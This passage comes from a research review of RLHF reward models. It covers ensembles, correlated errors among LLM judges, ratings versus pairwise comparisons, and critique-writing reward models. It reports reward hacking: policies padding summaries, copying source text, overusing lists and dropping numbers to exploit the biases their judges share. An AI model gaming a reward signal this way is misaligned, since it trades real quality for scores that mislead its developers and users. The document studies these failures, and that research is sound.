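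The 25 models performed almost equally on ordinary feedback data. At the largest size, they picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. They differed more in best-of-$n$ selection. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above a typical summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and 1.68 when scored by models from other copies. The gain therefore shrank by about a ninth with a different fine-tuning seed and by about a quarter with a different pretraining seed. Changing only the fine-tuning seed misses more than half of the error that changing the pretraining seed can reveal.

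The team then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a *fine-tune ensemble* start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a *pretrain ensemble* is pretrained separately. The team picked the TL;DR summary with the highest average score from 64 candidates. The table shows how often it beat a summary from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward signal | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
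|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, the fine-tune ensemble raised the win rate by 2 points and the pretrain ensemble by 4.7. Model size mattered at least as much. A single model of 3 billion parameters did as well as five separately pretrained models of 770 million, which together have more parameters. All these win rates are probably too high, because the larger model used for evaluation was trained on the same comparisons and may share errors with the models under test. The team therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. The pretrain ensemble also still beat the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR, but the two did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

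Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-64 selection does, and ensembles gave less protection during reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 made the policy worse with every reward signal. The larger model's score for the policy fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble.

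### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

To see what the policies were exploiting, Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on each member of a pretrain ensemble and another on the average of all five. On Helpfulness, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the feedback data, but about 50% of replies from the policies trained on the ensemble and on three of its five members. On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied twice as much text from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and lost their numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

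The XSum/NLI reward models learned from labels on single items rather than from comparisons. Each item pairs a text with a claim, and the label records whether the text supports the claim. This format is closer to a rating or a verifier's verdict, but the models still shared errors. Ensembles gave their smallest gains on this task, and the two kinds of ensemble differed little. The team suspects that brevity is such a simple way to score well that every model rewards it.

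However, the comparison models on TL;DR shared a bias toward long summaries, while the factuality models shared a bias toward short ones, so averaging the two might have kept length under control. We can't attribute this difference to the feedback format, because the two tasks also used different data and measured different qualities. Averaging could also have failed, because the TL;DR policy was copying from the post as well, and a factuality model should not penalize a sentence copied from its source. A long summary made of copied sentences could score well on both signals, like the padded fifth candidate in the schedule example.

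Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared hacks to extrapolation. Ensemble members tend to disagree on outputs close to the line between good and bad, which usefully signals uncertainty. Far from the training data, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the feedback covers summaries of 20 to 40 tokens, and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Three reward models agree on a 30-token summary but have learned to add 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 points for each extra token. If the policy pads the summary to 80 tokens, the three scores rise by 4, 5 and 6 points. The models now disagree more, but even the lowest score rewards the padding. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, one of the conservative rules the team tried, still leaves a gain of about 4 points.

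Disagreement between reward models can grow while a hack continues. Every 2,000 training steps on TL;DR, the team took five new summaries of each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all under a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretrained copies. This can happen even though every model overrates all five summaries. If all five are long and full of copied text, rewarding length and copying no longer separates them, and the ranking depends on details that each model scores differently. The fall in correlation therefore doesn't show that the models were starting to penalize the hack.

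Adding variety after pretraining seems to postpone the problem. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of one model into eight "experts", trained them on comparisons and merged them back into a single reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, most versions of this method produced policies with higher gold scores than averaging four differently seeded reward models did, but the gold scores still declined after a peak.

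### Biases from the base model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already suspected that pretraining was the problem. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from one pretrained model, giving each member a new random final layer and its own random selection of comparisons. They hoped that disagreement between members would show which comparisons were worth paying people to label. But reward models trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way were no more accurate than models trained on comparisons chosen at random.

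To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with the predictions of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. They conjectured that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar, and they suggested pretraining several models. The later results on T5 support the conjecture, since separately pretrained models made more varied errors. But separate pretraining was only a partial remedy, at least when the models shared an architecture and a source of text.

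Base models from different companies differ more, and some of the difference survives reward training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom.

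The bias was there before the reward training. The formula for the best policy under a given reward also works in reverse. For any two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Christian and colleagues used a version of this score that gives more weight to words the models are likely to produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, and the gap was mostly wider for larger models.

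Next, they trained their own reward models on the two base models, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing the gap between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and that many still did not close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. In another team's pair of reward models, the gap was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

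These experiments measure a bias rather than an error rate, because "love" and "freedom" are both acceptable answers. Reward models with different bases have different biases, which can partly cancel in an ensemble. But a comparison model and a rating model built on the same base would both start with that base's biases, and the experiments did not test whether ratings remove them faster than comparisons do.

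### Judges from different companies

A panel of models from several companies does better, as expected if the base model causes much of the shared error, but the gain is small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

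Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so replacing weak judges with strong ones can make a panel less diverse. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had given the same one. In reward training, a language-model judge will tend to reward the mistakes it shares with the policy, even if the policy doesn't search for loopholes. The judge's errors therefore need to be independent of the policy's errors as well as those of the other judges.

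Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula their nine verdicts were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

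Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. A developer who accepts unanimous verdicts and sends only disputed outputs to people for review would never see those errors. The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, so *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recommends outside checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier.

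Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent either. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because the majority of annotators defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted.

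Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answer options made almost no difference, with effective numbers of 2.17 and 2.15 respectively. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The effective number fell to 1.94, and the majority vote lost almost three points of accuracy. All nine judges received the same new prompt in each test, so the results show that rewording doesn't make different models err more independently of each other, but not whether one model makes different errors under different prompts.

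Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) varied both the model and the prompt in *SynthAVE*, which had language models check product data, for example whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models, each with three different prompts, gave 21 judge configurations. Errors from two prompts for the same model had a correlation of 0.53, compared with an average of 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of products, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9% and a single configuration averaged 88.0%. Changing the prompt therefore changes some of a model's errors, but fewer than changing the model does.

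| Panel | Signals | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 9 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, pairwise comparisons | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The Amazon panel performed much better than its effective number might suggest. It was right on 95% of products, three points more than its best member, and an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none of them. Part of the contrast with Kohli is probably due to the task, since it is rarely debatable whether a description mentions a colour. The labelling method also made the panel look better, because the team accepted the label from the program that generated each product, without human review, whenever the majority vote matched it. The expert therefore audited only verdicts on which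 the whole panel and the program already agreed. Finding no errors in 100 such verdicts is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%.

Correlations between models' errors can also make the models seem more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one possible cause, but the outcome of an uncertain event also affects every forecaster's error in the same way. Two people who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if neither knows the other's methods. Judgments of existing text depend less on uncertain outcomes, so the correlations of about 0.4 in the judge panels are probably a better guide for reward signals.

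### What a new format would have to change

None of these experiments varied the feedback format while keeping the judge and the items fixed. Kohli ran the same nine judges on a second task, in which they picked the better of two responses. The effective number was 1.99, so the judges shared errors about as much in comparisons as in labelling sentence pairs. But the two tasks used different items, so the results don't show whether a judge's errors in one format coincide with its errors in the other. Combining the formats could still bring a large gain, even though the effective number is low within each.

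A new feedback format can change what information training extracts from a judgment, but it doesn't remove the biases of the labelers or of a shared base model. A comparison model trained on people's choices of slightly longer summaries may keep raising scores as summaries get longer, while a rubric can award points for including a particular fact and none for padding. A program that counts tokens doesn't extrapolate, because it applies the same rule to an 80-token summary as to a 30-token one.

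*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* comes closest to testing a different mechanism on the same items. It compares language models that reason before they answer with two *decision models*, Jev and Decider, which write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. On seven datasets with graded criteria, the researchers checked how the language models judged the items behind each decision model's 12 most confident errors per dataset. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, given how often they chose that answer on comparable items. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

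When several people had rated an item that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed about it, so some of these errors may be defensible judgments. Even so, a very different kind of output did little to keep errors from coinciding. But all the judges read the same criteria and chose from the same levels, so they all answered the same question.

The Amazon correlations give a rough standard for how much a second feedback format adds. Two prompts for one model, with a correlation of 0.53, are worth 1.3 independent signals, while two different models, at 0.34, are worth 1.5. If the errors in a judge's ratings and comparisons correlate at about 0.5, the second format adds no more than a reworded prompt would. If the correlation is below 0.34 and the two formats are about equally accurate, a developer gains more by asking the same judge in a new format than by adding a judge from another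 company.

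## Do ratings and pairwise comparisons make different mistakes?

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that judges' separate scores for two responses disagreed with their direct comparisons on almost 60% of pairs, both for people and for a language model. Averaging the two formats should cancel part of the error if each has its own biases, but most of the conflicts involve a tie in one format, and many of the others probably come from noise. The clearest sign of a real difference is that language-model judges favour a confident or wordy tone much more when they compare responses than when they rate them.

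### Counting the conflicts

Bansal and his co-authors, at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected responses to several thousand instructions from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated each response from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of responses. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Crowdworkers also rated and compared the responses in 500 of the pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into verdicts, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4, and equal ratings tied.

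The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Its tables separate mild conflicts from severe ones:

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same verdict expected by chance | 33% | 38% |

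Ratings and pairwise comparisons pick opposite winners in only a small minority of all cases, but they agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, given each format's share of ties and wins. When both formats pick a winner, they pick opposite ones 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. The researchers checked one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, giving full credit for the same verdict and half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring, agreement between people's ratings and people's comparisons was 63.1%, so changing the format seems to cause about as much disagreement as changing the person.

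That is only a rough test because the 63.1% compares two panels of three people, which should agree more often than one person agrees with a panel. The format may therefore still cause some of the conflict. Different crowdworkers also did the ratings and the comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both, so its results are clearer evidence about format.

### Noise, different standards or different biases

An earlier formula split each signal's error into a shared part $b$ and a separate part $u$. If $R$ stands for ratings and $C$ for comparisons, both on a common scale, the difference between them is

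$$\hat r_R-\hat r_C=(r^*+b+u_R)-(r^*+b+u_C)=u_R-u_C$$

The shared bias cancels out of the difference between the two formats, so ratings and comparisons could conflict on most pairs and still both overrate the same padded summary. The separate parts also include random noise, which a developer can reduce by collecting more labels in the same format. A second format is therefore worth paying for only if its $u$ contains a stable bias that the first format lacks.

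A third possibility is that the formats measure different qualities. Suppose raters mainly check whether a response follows the instructions, while people comparing two responses choose the more interesting one. Combining the formats would then produce a compromise between the two qualities. A developer may want that compromise, but it wouldn't mean that either format corrects the other's mistakes.

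Much of the evidence suggests that conflicts between the two formats come from noise. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, when both formats picked a winner, people's ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average if the formats agreed and by 1.28 if they didn't. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings differed by 1.22 and 1.12. Conflicts are therefore more common on close pairs, where a small random error can change the winner. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise argues that the closeness of a pair affects how often a language-model judge contradicts itself and how often it contradicts people.

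Asking a judge the same question repeatedly shows how noisy its answers are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models often picked a different winner when they repeated a comparison, including on pairs to which they gave nearly equal scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that ratings vary too, with at least one in five differing from the judge's most frequent score.

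Rounding explains many of the ties. In the same paper, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses in each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. The response GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, the same rating in 42.5%, and the lower rating in only 7.4%.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how many conflicts between ratings and comparisons a finer scale removes. They had each judge score responses out of 100 instead of 5, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. Conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Coarse scoring therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the conflicts, and the rest could be noise or bias.

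The conflict between ratings and comparisons nearly disappears when the same people give both. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked annotators to rate two responses and then say which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. This probably overstates natural agreement. Annotators who have just rated one response 4 and the other 2 are unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one, and the team had also discarded outlying judgments and the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

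Seeing both responses at once may affect judgments more than having to choose between them. In a further test by Bansal and colleagues, ratings given to two responses side by side conflicted with ratings given separately on 58% of 500 pairs. Ratings conflict with comparisons about as often, even though both sets of ratings in this test used the same seven-point scale. Repeating the separate ratings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

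In the NVIDIA data, ratings and comparisons may also share a bias towards the second response. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. In the ratings, the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a difference of 5.4 points. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. If annotators favour what they read last, both formats have almost the same bias, and averaging them would not reduce it.

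Bansal and colleagues suggest that people apply different standards when they rate responses than when they compare them. According to their abstract, people who rate favour dense responses, while people who compare favour accurate ones. The evidence for this is weak, and their main example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling". One response was short and partly followed the instructions, while the other was a long story about two people and an orange that broke most of them. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one of these called the short response "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the short response a 4 and the story a 2 because it ignored the instructions.

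The paper's statistics don't show a general preference for dense responses in either ratings or comparisons. When people compared responses, the ones they preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words and had almost the same number of distinct words. Ratings didn't rise with length either.

### Each format favours its own reward model

If conflicts between ratings and comparisons were only noise, reward models trained on many labels would average most of it out, and models trained on either format would make similar choices. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model selected the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People then used both formats to judge the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points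 each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

| People's judgments | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better when evaluated in the format it was trained on. The difference under ratings is too small to mean much, since a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about 4 points. But the pattern recurred more clearly when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge and the reward models had a different architecture. The model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons.

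The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the training loss doesn't explain it. The model trained on converted ratings did better under ratings (46% to 42%) and worse under comparisons (45% to 47.3%). The labels themselves must therefore differ in some systematic way that a reward model can learn.

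This result is stronger evidence of a real difference between formats than the 60% conflict rate. It doesn't show which format is mistaken, because the experiment had no trusted labels. The comparison-trained model may be better at finding good responses, or at finding responses with features that win comparisons. Either way, a developer who evaluates a policy only in the format used for training will probably overestimate the improvement.

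### What sways a judge in each format

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested specific biases. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, and recorded which response each of four language-model judges preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a different tone, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The table shows how often the rewritten response then won, averaged across the judges.

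| Change to the losing response | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More polite and agreeable | 9.7% | 34.9% |

A change of tone reversed nearly four times as many comparisons as ratings. Some of these reversals may come from the rewriting itself rather than the tone, since almost any change can reverse a close comparison.

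Ratings are coarse, so a judge who mildly prefers one of two good responses can still give both the same rating. This could also explain part of the gap. In a second experiment, the judges assessed pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in tone, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both responses the same rating in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the responses directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties.

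In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges of recorded speech, one judge gave normal and louder versions of the same speech identical average ratings, yet chose the louder version in 59% of comparisons. Across judges, comparisons favoured speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, while ratings showed no consistent preference for it. The researchers attribute the identical ratings to the scale's limited resolution. If they are right, the judge has the same bias in both formats, and a finer scale would reveal it in the ratings too.

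Tripathi and colleagues also compared a response that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them, then made the worse response more assertive. When it broke one or two instructions, the judges' comparisons became much less accurate, while their ratings stayed about as accurate as before. Coarse scoring can't easily explain this result, because the ratings evidently did distinguish the two responses. Tone often outweighed a broken instruction in comparisons but not in ratings, so the format changed how much weight the judges gave it.

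Combining formats is worthwhile when they make different mistakes. For example, a policy trained only on comparisons could earn a higher reward by sounding more confident. If tone doesn't affect the ratings, averaging the two signals roughly halves that extra reward.

The effect of length is less predictable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. But a longer summary may also contain more important information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by padding some responses with filler and cutting others short. All five judges preferred complete responses to truncated ones. Three also preferred the padded responses, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred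 the shorter version. A bias found in one judge's comparisons may therefore be absent or reversed in another's.

Ratings have weaknesses too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that verbosity and tone sway comparisons more, but that single ratings are more vulnerable to adversarial responses, which are designed to get a high score regardless of quality. This vulnerability may matter more in training than a bias towards confident prose, because a format that resists three planned changes of tone could still fail under thousands of steps of optimisation.

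Some biases are specific to a format but hard for a policy to exploit. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that judges using a written scale tend to choose scores at particular positions in the list, some favouring the first option and others the last. Judges comparing two responses are similarly biased by the order of the responses. The policy controls neither order, and developers can shuffle both, so different position biases in the two formats are not evidence that each format protects against the other's exploitable errors.

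None of these results gives the correlation between one judge's errors in the two formats. The speech study comes close, since two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.14 and 0.10 with their own comparisons of the same items. But these correlations are between verdicts, not errors, and noise or rounding could make them low. The formatting experiment is better suited because a program can check which response followed more instructions. Counting the pairs on which a judge favours the worse response in both formats would give the error correlation directly.

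### What comparisons leave undetermined

Ratings may also help for a reason unrelated to independent mistakes. A reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still have large errors, and ratings can limit some of them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example. Suppose a developer collects two groups of responses to a risky question, helpful answers ($A$) and refusals ($B$). Labelers compare answers with answers and refusals with refusals, but never an answer with a refusal. Now add a constant $M$ to the true reward of every answer and subtract it from that of every refusal:

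$$\hat r(x,y)=\begin{cases} r^*(x,y)+M & \text{if } y\in A\\ r^*(x,y)-M & \text{if } y\in B\end{cases}$$

The constant cancels in every comparison the labelers made, so the Bradley–Terry loss stays at its minimum no matter how large $M$ is. But the policy does choose between answers and refusals. With $M=2$ and a penalty weight of $\beta=1$, training makes the odds of answering rather than refusing $e^4\approx55$ times higher than they should be.

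Recording how strongly labelers prefer the winner, the paper's proposed remedy, wouldn't fix this example. The gap between two refusals doesn't depend on $M$, so the strength of a preference within one group can't be used to infer anything about the other group. Comparisons between the groups would help, and so would ratings, which place answers and refusals on one scale.

Preference strength does help with another problem, deciding which improvements matter most. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a second that improves the style on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although almost anyone would prefer the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the winners of comparisons can always select the best available model.

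The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength from how often one response beats another. But a response with an obvious spelling mistake and a response with dangerous medical advice might both lose nearly every time, which would make the two faults look equally serious. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so how often a response wins within a pair can't be measured.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, which took 6% to 10% longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. That test favours the model trained on amounts, much as evaluation by comparison favoured the comparison-trained model in the earlier experiment. But training on amounts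 also improved results on Arena-Hard, an outside benchmark.

Ordinary ratings show only roughly how much better one response is than another. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Ratings also hide differences at the top of the scale, because a response that already has the highest score can't be rated below a better one. Crowdworkers in the study by Bansal and colleagues gave many responses a perfect 7.

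One advantage of training on a bounded scale is that it tends to limit the size of the model's errors. NVIDIA's ratings model usually gives scores between 0 and 4, the range of its labels, so its errors should rarely exceed 4 points. NVIDIA's best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, but the units differ, so the wider range doesn't prove that its errors are larger.

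The same team tested how much magnitude matters by training reward models from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on both kinds of label for the same responses. In one version, they multiplied each comparison's loss by the stated strength of the preference $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$L=-m\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that asks reward models to pick the better of two responses.

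| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, winners only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then comparisons, winners only | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons, weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Adding preference strength to the comparisons closed most of their gap with ratings. This suggests that the ratings model did better mainly because its labels recorded magnitude, not because ratings avoid the mistakes of comparisons. Training on both formats reduced the error rate from 7.0% to 6.3%, but a second set of ratings might have done the same. The ratings model and the strength-weighted comparison model were both least accurate on difficult chat questions, at 84.2% and 83.5%. These averages don't show whether the models failed on the same questions, but they give no sign that the formats have different weaknesses.

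## Do written critiques catch mistakes that scores miss?

Writing a critique before scoring can catch mistakes that a direct score misses, most clearly in mathematics, where the critique checks a solution step by step. It is still unclear whether the two kinds of score are worth combining, because the main experiments report average accuracy, not how often a critique-based score and a direct score are wrong on the same outputs. Models that write critiques also often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

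### From critique to reward

An ordinary reward model computes its score in a single pass. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built one that writes first. It keeps the part of the language model that produces text and adds a second part that produces a score. To score an output $y$, it samples a critique $c$ and then computes a score from the prompt, the output and the critique together. It can also sample $N$ critiques and average the resulting scores:

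$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,c_i),\qquad c_i\sim p(c\mid x,y)$$

One critique of the wrong-week summary might point out the error and lead to a score of 2, while another might praise the fluent prose and lead to a 5, for an average of 3.5.

The team first trained the reward model to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. They then replaced these with the reward model's own critiques and trained the score on pairwise comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The replacement matters because the finished model scores responses using only its own critiques. Training the score on the larger model's critiques instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 3.0 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

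On RewardBench, the critique models were 4.65 and 5.84 points more accurate than direct models of the same two sizes. In best-of-16 selection, they raised the win rate of the chosen answers by only 1.84 and 0.89 points. Some of the improvement may come from extra supervision from the 405B model, since the direct models were trained on its verdicts but not on its critiques.

Averaging up to 16 critiques added at most 0.7 points on reasoning tasks and nothing in the other categories. The small gain suggests that most of the remaining errors recur in nearly every critique the model writes.

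*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) drops the separate scoring part. Its model writes a check of a solution, then answers "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 checks. In one example, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each before a 20% discount, but the proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A direct reward model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the model that wrote out the expected price scored it 0.0015. On a harder problem with an algebra mistake, the direct model scored the solution 0.827, and the model that wrote a check scored it 0.438, only narrowly rejecting the wrong answer.

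Selecting solutions with these checks raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on grade-school problems from 73% to 93.4%. But the language model that wrote the training checks could see a reference solution, so the critique model learned from information that a direct model trained on correctness labels did not have.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) review later work in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and find that reward models that write critiques typically outperform those that score directly, given the same base model, on some reasoning tasks, especially when selecting among several answers. Critique-writing models are also slower, because a critique can take hundreds of tokens, while a direct score takes about as much computation as a single token.

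### What average accuracy leaves open

Suppose a direct score picks the wrong output in 20% of pairs, and a critique-based score does so in 15%. The improvement of 5 points is compatible with very different patterns of error:

| | Greatest possible overlap | Independent errors | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores wrong | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Mistakes the critique corrects | 5% | 17% | 20% |
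| New mistakes the critique introduces | 0% | 12% | 15% |
| Error correlation | 0.84 | 0 | −0.21 |

If the errors overlap as much as possible, a developer should replace the direct score with the critique-based one. In the other two cases, combining the scores could remove many more errors. Ankner and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the same 2,985 pairs, so the overlap could be counted from the individual verdicts, but the paper reports only accuracies.

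For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated and compared responses and wrote down why they preferred one. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write such a justification and then name the winner, and another to name only the winner. The version that wrote justifications was less accurate on RewardBench overall (88.1% versus 90.0%) and on mathematics and code (84.9% versus 90.9%), but more accurate on difficult chat questions (82.2% versus 80.0%). The two versions may therefore have different weaknesses, although the gain on chat questions is small enough to be chance. Both were less accurate than the model the team trained on ratings.

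Imitating human critiques has had disappointing results in other experiments too. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found no significant improvement from training a reward model to reproduce annotators' short notes until the researchers expanded the notes. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to imitate 12,000 human critiques. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the smaller model and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the larger one. Both models did better, at 65.9% and 67.4% respectively, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts and used a larger set of comparisons.

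### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

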